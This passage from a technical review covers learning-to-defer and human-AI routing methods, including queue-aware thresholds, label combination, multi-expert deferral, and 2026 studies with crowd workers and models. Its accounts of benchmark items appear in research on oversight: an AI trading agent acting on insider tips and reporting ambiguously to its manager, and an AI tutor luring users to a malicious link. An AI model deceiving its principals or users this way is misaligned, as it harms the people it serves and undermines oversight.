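where $r_k$ is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods in which people view it, and $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ converts losses into queue lengths. If $\beta=0.05$, a type with an expected loss of 200 over its lifetime joins the queue as long as no more than 10 similar posts are waiting. A type with an expected loss of 60 joins only if no more than 3 are. When a reviewer is free, the system picks the type with the largest product of review speed and number waiting, and takes the oldest post of that type.

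The extra loss compared with an ideal use of the reviewers can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime with fixed thresholds, but grows at most with the square root of that lifetime with BACID. A lifetime 100 times as long therefore raises BACID's bound about tenfold. BACID adapts to a busy day without a forecast because the queue shows how busy the reviewers are.

#### Posts that nobody reviews

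BACID requires the losses $r_k$ as input, but the system may have to learn them from the reviews. A standard approach is to assume that reviewing a poorly understood type is as valuable as the evidence allows. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail, using an example with two types of post. Text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the system has this information. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but the system has no information about them when they first appear.

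People view videos for a much shorter time than text, so fewer videos join the queue. The text queue is then always longer, and reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. With no reviews to learn from, the system estimates that the videos' average harm is zero and leaves them all up.

An extended version, *OLBACID*, accounts for both the benefit of a review to the post itself and what the system would learn from it. If it is still uncertain whether a type of post should be kept or removed, the system can put a post of that type in a separate queue that reviewers handle first. This queue never holds more than one post, so reviews done for learning can't take up all of the reviewers' time.

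### A threshold that moves with the queue

KL-PBD, an algorithm presented in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, applies similar ideas to a language model that answers questions. It sorts the answers by confidence level, for example by how many of 20 generated answers agree. Let $h$ be the model's accuracy at one of these levels and $c$ the cost of a wrong answer. Giving the model's answer then has an expected cost of $c(1-h)$. Let $M$ be the cost of putting one more case in the queue, which includes the review itself and the extra waiting it causes for this and later cases. The system should defer when $c(1-h)>M$, or

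$$h<1-\frac{M}{c}.$$

With $c=10$ and a short queue that makes $M=2$, the system defers answers from any level with an accuracy below 0.8. If the queue grows and $M$ rises to 6, the threshold drops to 0.4, and the model gives many answers that would have gone to a person when the queue was short. If $M$ exceeds $c$, no answer is worth deferring.

The algorithm calculates $M$ by working backwards from the last expected case. For each possible queue length, it compares the expected future cost with and without one more case. This requires the usual review speed and how often each confidence level occurs, both of which the system can measure as it runs. If people tire with every case, as Zhang and colleagues assume, $M$ should also include the resulting errors on later cases, but KL-PBD leaves them out.

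#### Starting with a low opinion of the model

The accuracy $h$ is harder to learn because the system gets feedback on the model's accuracy only when an expert reviews an answer. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level but happens to be right in the first three cases reviewed, which has a one in eight chance. A system that used the plain average would estimate the model's accuracy at 100%, stop deferring at that level, and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate.

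KL-PBD avoids this by using a low estimate, which starts at zero for every level. Once $n$ reviews are complete and a share $\hat h$ of them found the model right, it uses the smallest accuracy $q\le\hat h$ for which

$$n\left[\hat h\log\frac{\hat h}{q}+(1-\hat h)\log\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right]\;\le\;\log T+\log\log T,$$

where $T$ is the total number of cases. The expression in brackets measures how surprising the reviews would be if the true accuracy were $q$. For 100,000 cases, three right answers out of three give an estimate of only 1%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. The system therefore defers many answers at first, though it defers fewer when the queue is long.

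Reviews also arrive late, and a deferred case counts towards $n$ only when its review is complete. The queue's maximum length limits how many results can be outstanding. KL-PBD's extra loss, compared with a system that knew every accuracy from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, provided no accuracy is very close to a threshold without being equal to it. Otherwise, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. No algorithm can do much better in general.

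#### Tests without human reviewers

The tests used school mathematics problems, harder mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with two small Qwen models that generated 20 answers per question. Each run drew 100,000 questions from these sets, with repeats. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The reviewer had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. With these penalties, the ideal rule never defers an answer that has more than a 69% chance of being right.

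Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on the mathematics problems, where a simpler rule that took 80% agreement to mean 80% accuracy did about as well as KL-PBD. It was a poor guide on the medical questions, where even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. The simpler rule's extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest extra cost on all three question sets with both models, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's, so KL-PBD is more cautious than it needs to be.

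Algorithms that ignored the queue generally did much worse when reviews were slow, but were competitive when every review finished before the next question arrived. Accounting for the queue therefore helps only when reviewers can't keep up.

These tests used the answer keys as the "experts", and the theory also assumes that experts are always right. Lykouris and Weng make the same assumption about moderators. This assumption does the most harm on cases that people often get wrong. With $c=10$ and $M=3.5$, the threshold is 0.65. In the example of 1,000 cases, KL-PBD would then stop deferring type B, where the model is right 70% of the time, but keep deferring type C, where the person is less accurate than the model. So when the queue is long and reviews are scarcest, KL-PBD would have the same fault as ranking by confidence.

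Mistaken reviews would also distort what the system learns. If type C consists of yes-or-no questions, and the person and the model err independently, they agree on only 51% of them. The system would then estimate the model's accuracy at 51% instead of the true 60%, and defer even more.

A better rule would multiply the person's advantage in accuracy by the cost of an error and defer when the result exceeds $M$. Type B would then go to the person whenever $M$ is below 2, and type C never would. But the service would need true labels from another source to measure that advantage, since reviews don't show the reviewer's own mistakes.

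## Consulting a person without handing over the decision

All the rules so far use only one answer per case. If the system defers, the model's prediction has no effect on the result, and if it doesn't, nobody asks the person. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that this discards information. They illustrate the objection with a task in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four labels is right. Suppose the labels are groups of emergency patients. The model sees only $x_1$, which summarises the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns only $x_2$, from talking to the patient. Each combination of facts leads to one group with probability 1:

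| Vital signs $x_1$ | History $x_2$ | True group | Possible groups, given $x_1$ | Possible groups, given $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 |

The model and the doctor can each narrow a patient's possible groups to two. If each then guesses at random, each is right half the time, and so is any system that routes patients between them without information about which guess is correct. Even an oracle that picked the correct guess whenever there was one would be right only 75% of the time, because both guesses are wrong for a quarter of patients. A predictor that combines the two pairs is always right, because they have only one group in common.

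The figure of one half depends on the random guessing. A doctor who always picked the lower of the two numbers would be right about every patient with $x_1=0$. A system that deferred those patients to the doctor and left the rest to the model would be right 75% of the time, still well below the accuracy of the predictor with both facts.

The doctor doesn't even have to report the history. Suppose the true group is 0, the model guesses 1 and the doctor guesses 2. Both are wrong, but the doctor would guess 2 only if $x_2=0$, which leaves groups 0 and 2. The vital signs rule out group 2, so the group must be 0.

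### Combining a label with the model's probabilities

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, make this kind of inference from the person's record of errors. Let $T(y,m)$ be the share of past cases with true label $y$ that the person labelled $m$, and let $\pi_y(x)$ be the model's calibrated probability for label $y$. When the person answers $m$, the combined probability of $y$ is

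$$\Pr(Y=y\mid m,x)=\frac{T(y,m)\,\pi_y(x)}{\sum_k T(k,m)\,\pi_k(x)}.$$

For the emergency patient, the model gives groups 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. The doctor answers 2 for half the patients in group 0 and for none in group 1, so when the doctor answers 2, the formula gives group 0 a probability of 1.

The result is less clear with real data. In one of Kerrigan and colleagues' examples, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear as a dog, while the model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78. Combining the person's label with the model's output still gave "bear" the highest probability, at 0.74.

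On CIFAR-10H, the person's error rate was 4.62%, the model's was 6.10% and the combination's was 2.85%. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. About ten labelled cases were enough to fit the method, although a table for ten classes has 100 entries, because the method starts by assuming that the person is usually right and uses the data only to adjust that assumption. A version that used only the model's top label, without its probabilities, did not produce an effective combination on CIFAR-10H.

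A bare answer is much less useful when there are only two possible labels. For any given input, a system can turn a yes-or-no answer into a decision in just four ways: always say yes, always say no, follow the answer or reverse it. The first two ignore the person, so the model might as well answer. Following the answer is deferral, and reversing it makes sense only if the person is wrong most of the time. If the person does better than that, no other way of using a bare label can improve on the best deferral rule.

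### Asking for more than a label

Pugnana and colleagues propose a system that decides when to ask and can use other kinds of feedback. It has an ordinary classifier $h(x)$ and an enriched predictor $g(x,u)$, where $u$ is whatever the person provides, such as a label, a degree of certainty or a test result. If $\ell$ is the loss, the system asks when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),Y)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(x,u),Y)\mid x]>\tau.$$

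The developer sets $\tau$ to limit the share of cases for which the system requests a person's label, as with a budget for deferrals. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which $g$ repeats that label.

In an artificial task, a simulated expert and the model each saw two of four useful features. When the system asked the expert about every case, the enriched predictor beat the expert by roughly 20 percentage points. The gains were smaller on about 4,400 chest X-rays, where the task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When the feedback was only a label, the system did no better than deferral, which is consistent with the argument about two labels. When the feedback was the share of doctors who had reported each of four conditions, the system beat deferral by up to about 5 points.

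That comparison gives the new method an advantage. At least three doctors had read each image, and the richer feedback summarised all their opinions, while the deferral system received one simulated answer drawn from them. Some of the gain may therefore come from consulting more doctors. The system also had to ask about at least 95% of cases to beat both the simulated expert and the model, so it saved almost no human time.

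### Evidence that counts twice

Kerrigan and colleagues' formula assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the person's answers are unrelated to the model's probabilities. This can fail badly when both rely on the same evidence. Take the earlier 100 X-rays that look alike, 60 of them from patients with pneumonia. Suppose the model correctly reports 0.6, and a radiologist who sees only the image is right 85% of the time on ill and healthy patients in general. On these images, nothing visible separates the ill from the healthy, so her answer adds no information. But if she answers "no pneumonia", the formula gives

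$$\frac{0.15\times0.6}{0.15\times0.6+0.85\times0.4}\approx0.21$$

as the probability of pneumonia. The system switches to "no pneumonia", which is wrong for 60% of these patients.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that the formula can distort even a perfect model's probabilities in this way. They also tested the formula on the distorted ImageNet photographs, with labels from 145 people, and varied how well calibrated the model was. The best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. On images of skin lesions, the best-calibrated model did produce the best combination when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the simulated person used the same image network as the model, the worst-calibrated model gave the most accurate combination.

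A network that learns from both the input and the person's label doesn't need the independence assumption. Pitawela and colleagues use such a network for each type of annotator. On CIFAR-10H, the people were right 94.0% of the time, the model 97.1% and the combination 99.3%. At least one of the two was right on 99.8% of the images, so an oracle router would have reached 99.8%. The combination changed 0.4% of the people's right labels to wrong ones on CIFAR-10H and 7.3% on a set of clothing photographs.

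Pitawela and colleagues simulated the test labels from each annotator's error rate on each class. As with other simulated experts, the errors therefore did not depend on how hard an image was, and they were probably easier to correct than real ones. The method can also make very accurate people less accurate. One pathologist's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. The full system avoids this by working only with people who do worse than the model on a small test.

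Deferral works less well in the opposite situation, when the person has information that the router can't see. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a set of X-rays. A doctor is right on 95% of the half with informative patient records and on 35% of the rest. The doctor averages 65%, so the router gives every case to the model. If the router could see which records were informative, it could send those cases to the doctor and reach 82.5% accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining answers is the more natural design when the person knows much that the model doesn't. In this yes-or-no example, however, the doctor would also have to say how informative the records were, because a yes or no alone would not raise accuracy above 70%.

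### Correcting a biased answer

If the answer is a number, the system can adjust it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* gives the example of a weather forecaster who tracks daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. The forecaster's raw error may make a consultation look like a waste of money, even though the forecasts would be valuable with the bias removed. If the system consults the expert, its final prediction is

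$$\hat y=m+\Delta\big(m-h(x)\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's prediction, $m$ is the expert's answer and $\Delta$ is a correction that depends on how far apart they are. The system fixes the function $\Delta$ before it buys the answer. In the experiments, $\Delta$ was a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias or shrink an exaggerated difference.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, the model always predicts 0, and the expert's answer is always 0.3 too high. Both have a squared error of 0.09, so ordinary deferral would gain nothing from the expert. If the system subtracts 0.3 from the expert's answer, the result is exact, so consulting the expert is worthwhile whenever the penalty for doing so is below 0.09.

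The system learns the correction only from the answers it requests, so poor early corrections can stop it from requesting the answers that would improve them, much as a low estimate of an expert's accuracy can stop a system from deferring to that expert. The proposed algorithm accounts for this learning error and favours experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain. Under assumptions about the form of the corrections and errors, its extra loss over $T$ cases, relative to the best possible choices and corrections, grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$.

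On one artificial and three weather data sets, the system's total of squared error and fees was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On two of the weather sets, the system consulted an expert every time, so its gain did not come from choosing when to consult one. The experts were forecasting models and simulated sensors rather than people. A person who learned that the system always lowered their estimates might start to raise them, which would undo the correction.

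### Asking several experts

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, extend deferral from one expert to the $k$ most cost-effective ones. If expert $j$ charges a fee $\beta_j$, the simplest version ranks the experts by

$$\Pr(M_j\neq Y\mid x)+\beta_j$$

and asks the $k$ with the lowest totals. The model can be one of the candidates. Because the training loss doesn't depend on $k$, a developer can change the number of experts without retraining.

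In an adaptive version, $k$ depends on the case. An extra opinion is worth getting if it lowers the chance of a wrong joint answer by more than its fee, measured as a fraction of the loss from one error. For the earlier panel of three independent readers, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 9.6 percentage points more often than a single reader, so the two extra readings are worthwhile if their combined fee is below 0.096. On an easy case, where each reader is right 98% of the time, the combined fee must be below 0.019.

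*One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) reports that adapting $k$, the number of experts consulted, to each case gave higher accuracy at a lower consultation cost than asking one expert or a fixed number, on CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs. The benefit depends on the experts making different mistakes. Ranking experts individually may select three who were trained together and make the same mistakes.

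### Choosing what the expert sees

A system can also leave the decision to one expert and choose what information to provide. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, choose the expert and the advice together. If advice $k$ costs $\gamma_k$, the best rule picks the pair with the lowest

$$\Pr(\text{expert } j \text{ is wrong with advice } k\mid x)+\beta_j+\gamma_k,$$

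where "no advice" is one of the options and costs nothing. Suppose two doctors charge the same fee and a patient's records cost 0.03 to obtain:

| | Error without records | Error with records | Total cost with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Doctor B | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Doctor A is better without the records, but the best choice is doctor B with them. A system that chose the doctor before deciding whether to provide the records would choose doctor A.

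The rule can learn to pick the wrong expert if it is trained in an obvious way, by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. With exponential losses, training scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The 0.90 penalty raises the first expert's score, so the system picks the second, even though it would never have requested advice for the first.

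The proposed method instead estimates each pair's error rate, using one expert without advice as a reference. If a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases the reference gets wrong, and the reference errs on 20% of cases, the pair's error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. Since the reference's result is available for every training case, the developer does not need to collect advice for all of them.

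The method had the lowest average cost at every advice price tested, but the margins were small. At one price, its average cost on a fact-checking task was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard loss over all pairs. On a fraud-detection task, the costs were 0.253 and 0.258. The experts were all models. Advice to a human expert might include the model's own answer, which people may follow too readily or ignore.

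### When plain deferral is the better choice

Combining a model's answer with a person's can produce an answer that neither gave. In the emergency example, the system assigned the patient to group 0 after the model had predicted 1 and the doctor had chosen 2. If that decision harmed the patient, the doctor could not defend it as their own judgement. Deferral leaves a record of whether the model or the person decided each case. Kerrigan and colleagues also warn that people who cannot see how a system uses their answers may lose trust and eventually disengage.

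Deferral also requires less information than combining the model's and the person's predictions. It depends only on how likely each is to be right, while a combination also depends on which mistakes the person makes and whether the model tends to make them on the same cases.

It usually takes less human time as well, because a system that combines answers on every case needs a person for all of them, as an advisory system does. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose three people with independent errors, each as accurate as the one person in the example, decided the type B cases by majority. They would get 97.2% right, about 14 more correct decisions than one person would make, but they would need 600 answers instead of 200. If only 200 answers were available, three people could review 66 type B cases and add about 18 correct decisions to what the model gets right alone, while one person reviewing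 all 200 would add 40.

A service that can request only a few reviews and has a yes-or-no question should therefore start with plain deferral. Several opinions make sense when an error is far worse than an extra review and reviewers tend to make different mistakes. Correction suits numerical estimates with a stable bias, provided the true values arrive soon enough to learn from. If experts differ in how much they gain from extra information, it makes sense to choose the expert and the information together.

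Combining a person's answer with the model's is most attractive where a person already has to judge every case, because it then takes no extra human time. For example, a clinic where a doctor examines every patient and sorts skin lesions into seven diagnoses could use the doctor's label to rule out some of the model's candidates. The clinic would first need past cases with confirmed diagnoses to check whether the doctor and the model tend to misdiagnose the same lesions.

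## Tests with real people's answers

Most of the gains described so far come from simulated experts or from answers that people gave years earlier for another purpose. In 2026, two research teams asked people and language models the same questions, then tested whether a router could beat both.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,586 questions about science, facts, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the model's. At least three of more than 420 crowd workers also answered each question, and their majority answer counted as the panel's. Xu and colleagues set the routing thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

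On those 952 questions, the model scored 68.9%, the panels 49.9% and the best router 69.3%. The router got about four more questions right than the model did, and a test of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a true gain that small. The panels were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a router that always made the best choice would have scored about 78%.

Shi and colleagues ran a larger test, published in October, with 3,957 questions in eight sets. Three people answered each question alone, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%, and the panels without AI help scored 62.5%. An oracle router, which always picks a correct answer when one is available, would have scored 78.0%.

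People were also more useful partners for Sonnet than a second model was. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as the panels on the 3,163 test questions. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the panels would have scored 79.1% on them, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini, because the two models failed on the same questions more often than Sonnet and the panels did.

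The table shows scores, in per cent, for the six largest question sets and for all eight combined. The router estimated how likely the model and the people were to be right from how much the model's repeated answers agreed and how much the three people agreed.

| Task | Panel | Sonnet | Router | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding facts | 80.4 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
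| Spotting deceptive messages | 46.9 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Choosing the reply a user preferred | 46.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9 | 49.2 | 47.1 | 60.5 |
| Refusing unsafe household tasks | 84.7 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| All eight sets | 64.6 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 79.1 |

The router gained about 1 point out of the 12 available. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 configurations, each combining a question set, a confidence signal, a calibration method, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. For each configuration they used the routing policy that did best on the test questions, which biases the result in routing's favor. The average was still 0.3 points below the better single source. This comparison is demanding because the better source varies between question sets and isn't known in advance. On the household tasks, for example, the router beat Sonnet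 but did much worse than the panel alone.

These routers also had an advantage over a deferral rule because they used the panel's confidence, which required three people to answer every question before the router chose. A threshold on the model's confidence alone, which needs people only for the deferred questions, scored 69.2% in Xu and colleagues' test and 67.8% in Shi and colleagues'.

Even a perfect deferral rule could not have reached the oracle's scores. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, particularly on yes-or-no questions, and no rule can predict which guesses will be right. Some of the answer keys may also contain errors, since Shi and colleagues accepted question sets with labels that were at least 90% accurate. They also excluded tasks on which a screening model scored above 70%, so the potential gain from deferral is probably smaller on tasks that models already do well.

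### Why the routers gained so little

Suppose the model has a chance $w$ of being wrong on some question. Let $q_0$ be the panel's accuracy on questions the model gets wrong, and $q_1$ its accuracy on those the model gets right. Handing the question over gains $w\,q_0$ right answers on average and loses $(1-w)(1-q_1)$, so it pays when

$$w>\frac{1-q_1}{q_0+1-q_1}.$$

In Shi and colleagues' data, the panels corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors and would have replaced about 24% of its right answers with wrong ones. Deferring a question therefore improves expected accuracy only if Sonnet's chance of error is above a break-even point of about 39%. In Xu and colleagues' data, the panels corrected about 29% of the model's errors and would have replaced about 41% of its right answers with wrong ones, so the break-even point is about 59%. The tested routers left 93% to 99% of questions with the model.

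Finding such questions requires a confidence score that is lower when the model is wrong. The AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Agreement among the three people on the panel predicted less well whether the panel was right, with an AUROC of 0.64.

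An AUROC measured on a mixture of tasks can also overstate how well a score works within a single task. Xu and colleagues measured about 0.81 on 191 questions from all their sets, but about 0.50 on the 306 questions about deception. On a mixture, a score can get a high AUROC just by being lower for the hard sets than for the easy ones, which doesn't help a service whose cases are all of one kind.

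Calibration does not fix a weak ranking, because it hardly changes the order of the scores. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the scores on all their training questions together, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 across the pooled questions. Within a single set of questions it was still 0.14 to 0.18, because the scores were too high for some tasks and too low for others.

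A better AUROC would solve only part of the problem, because AUROC doesn't account for the person's errors. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, its accuracy was 37.7%, but the panels' accuracy also fell, from 49.9% overall to 35.2%. These questions resemble type C in the example of 1,000 cases, which is hard for the model and even harder for the person. Shi and colleagues found that when a model had low confidence, people did better than it on some tasks but not others. They looked at questions where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and either Sonnet or the panel was right, but not both. The panel was right on 33 of 50 such questions about culture and 11 of 28 reasoning puzzles.

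Routing by consistency also could not make many useful corrections, because the model was consistently wrong in those cases. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet accepted the task all five times in 39 cases where the panel correctly refused it. A router that follows the more consistent side, and defaults to the model in a tie, misses all 39 corrections.

Xu and colleagues had noticed patterns that suggested routing questions by their content instead. In conversations with a hidden agenda, people caught attempts to coax a researcher's email address out of the user, while the model caught suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose who should answer it. Averaged over the eight sets, this method scored 1.1 points below the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Rules drawn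 from one collection of questions did not work on others.

Shi and colleagues also tried something closer to learning to defer. They used 794 questions with known outcomes to train a small function that predicts whether the person or the model has the advantage. Its input was the internal state of an open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, after that model had read the question. On more than 3,100 test questions, the function sent 95.8% to people, which produced 13 more correct answers than sending them all to people. Most learning-to-defer experiments use tens of thousands of cases, and the result is weak evidence of what the method could do with that much training data.

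### Where routing helped

The clearest gains came on factual questions. In the table, the router scored 5 points higher than Sonnet and almost 6 points higher than the panel at finding facts. Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, and the best router using Gemini reached only 89.6%. Xu and colleagues' router raised accuracy on their factual questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, or three more correct answers out of 180.

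These results fit an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*. According to Xu and colleagues, the AI alone was 87.7% accurate in that study, people alone 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%. One reason may be that people can look facts up. In Xu and colleagues' test, all 12 factual questions that only the panel got right needed only one direct search, while the model did better on questions that chained several facts together.

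All the participants in the two 2026 studies were crowd workers. They could not be expected to match specialists on the graduate-level science questions in Xu and colleagues' test, where the panels scored 44.3%. A hospital's radiologists may likewise correct errors that crowd workers cannot. Developers have since released stronger models, which leave fewer errors to correct, and people may not catch the same share of those that remain.

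### Seeing the model's answer

In both studies, some people saw the model's suggestions before answering. Shi and colleagues showed one group Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall panel accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, compared with 62.5% for people working alone. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right.

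The people became slightly less accurate and much less useful as a check on the model, so a router has less to gain by sending questions to them. The share of questions that only the panel gets right falls from 12.7% to about 7%, which lowers the oracle's score from 78.0% to about 72%.

In one test item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. The answer key classed the report as not deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. The three people who saw the suggestions, which included both possible answers with reasons, all called the report deceptive and were less confident than those who had worked alone. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion chose the right one.

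Each condition had different participants, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that they were assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect. On the 122 low-confidence questions, showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. People alone had answered only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong correctly, so their accuracy on those could not have fallen far.

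Help that hides the model's overall answer can also mislead. Xu and colleagues had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer those it was sure of and leave the rest to a person. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model came up with ten smaller questions about gardening, the tutor's apparent subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. All 17 deception questions in this test ended with a wrong answer.

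Amin and colleagues' Bayesian model offers one explanation for why even informative advice can lower accuracy. People may count shared evidence twice, as Kerrigan and colleagues' formula can. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are ill, and a shadow on an X-ray raises the chance of illness to 70%. The doctor sees the shadow and estimates 70%, and the AI reports 70% from the same shadow. A doctor who treats these as two separate findings multiplies the odds, $\tfrac{7}{3}\times\tfrac{7}{3}$, and gets 84%, although the AI's report added no new evidence. In this model, if the evidence overlaps moderately, advice lowers people's accuracy when the AI is weak and raises it when the AI is strong enough. If the overlap is high, showing people the advice is never the best option.

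Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Jain and colleagues that people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

Most research on people working with AI concerns AI that advises a person. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The average is therefore weak evidence about systems that route each case to either a person or the AI.

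In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose that trust is part of the difficulty. In their model, people ignore the AI when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases they are confident about. If it disagrees on 30% of those, they take its advice on only 70% of the cases where they are unsure. If so, a classifier trained jointly with a deferral rule would make a poor adviser, because it is often wrong on the cases people know best, although people need never see those errors in a system that defers.

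### Hearing that the model deferred

A person may know that the system has deferred even if it hides its prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this knowledge with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Each of 198 participants judged whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs that a model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. The table gives people's accuracy, with the two approximate figures calculated from the published averages.

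| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, but showing them the prediction hurt. Bondi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who were told of the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

Wrong predictions hurt people's accuracy more than correct ones helped it. When people saw the prediction without the deferral message, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points on photographs the model had misjudged and rose by 5.1 points on the others. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model where it was right, so correct predictions had less room to improve their accuracy.

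The effect on a whole system can be small. In Bondi and colleagues' design, the model deferred only 1% of photographs, so an extra 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on those would add 0.035 points overall. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other data, other ways of using AI or other levels of expertise.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a different effect among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. For each disease, they decided whether to give the standard treatment. Everyone first handled three patients without AI. For the next six, half the clinicians saw a prediction for every disease. For the other half, the message "the model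 defers to you" replaced the predictions likely to mislead them.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the results measure how people reacted, not how well a deferral rule works. The table includes only decisions for which the system's prediction was misleading, whether the system showed or withheld it.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
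| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Or the diseases with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the rest, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

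The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, and tiredness may explain some of it because the cases without AI always came first. The rise in missed treatments, however, was statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues' participants answered one question per photograph, while these clinicians had to fill gaps in a partly completed list. This may be why a deferral message helped the first group and misled the second.

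Both experiments undermine the usual way of testing deferral rules, which reuses answers that people gave without AI. If clinicians are right 62% of the time alone but 55% after a deferral message, a rule based on the 62% figure will defer cases that a model with 58% accuracy should have kept. Developers should measure people's accuracy with the same messages and screens that the finished system will use.

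### Measuring the effect of deferral in service

A system in daily use produces such measurements itself, but comparing its deferred cases with the others would be misleading, because the deferred ones are usually harder. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a problem of cause and effect in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024). Let $O_i(1)$ be the outcome of case $i$ if the system defers it, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $O_i(0)$ be the outcome if it does not. The effect of deferring that case is

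$$\tau_i=O_i(1)-O_i(0).$$

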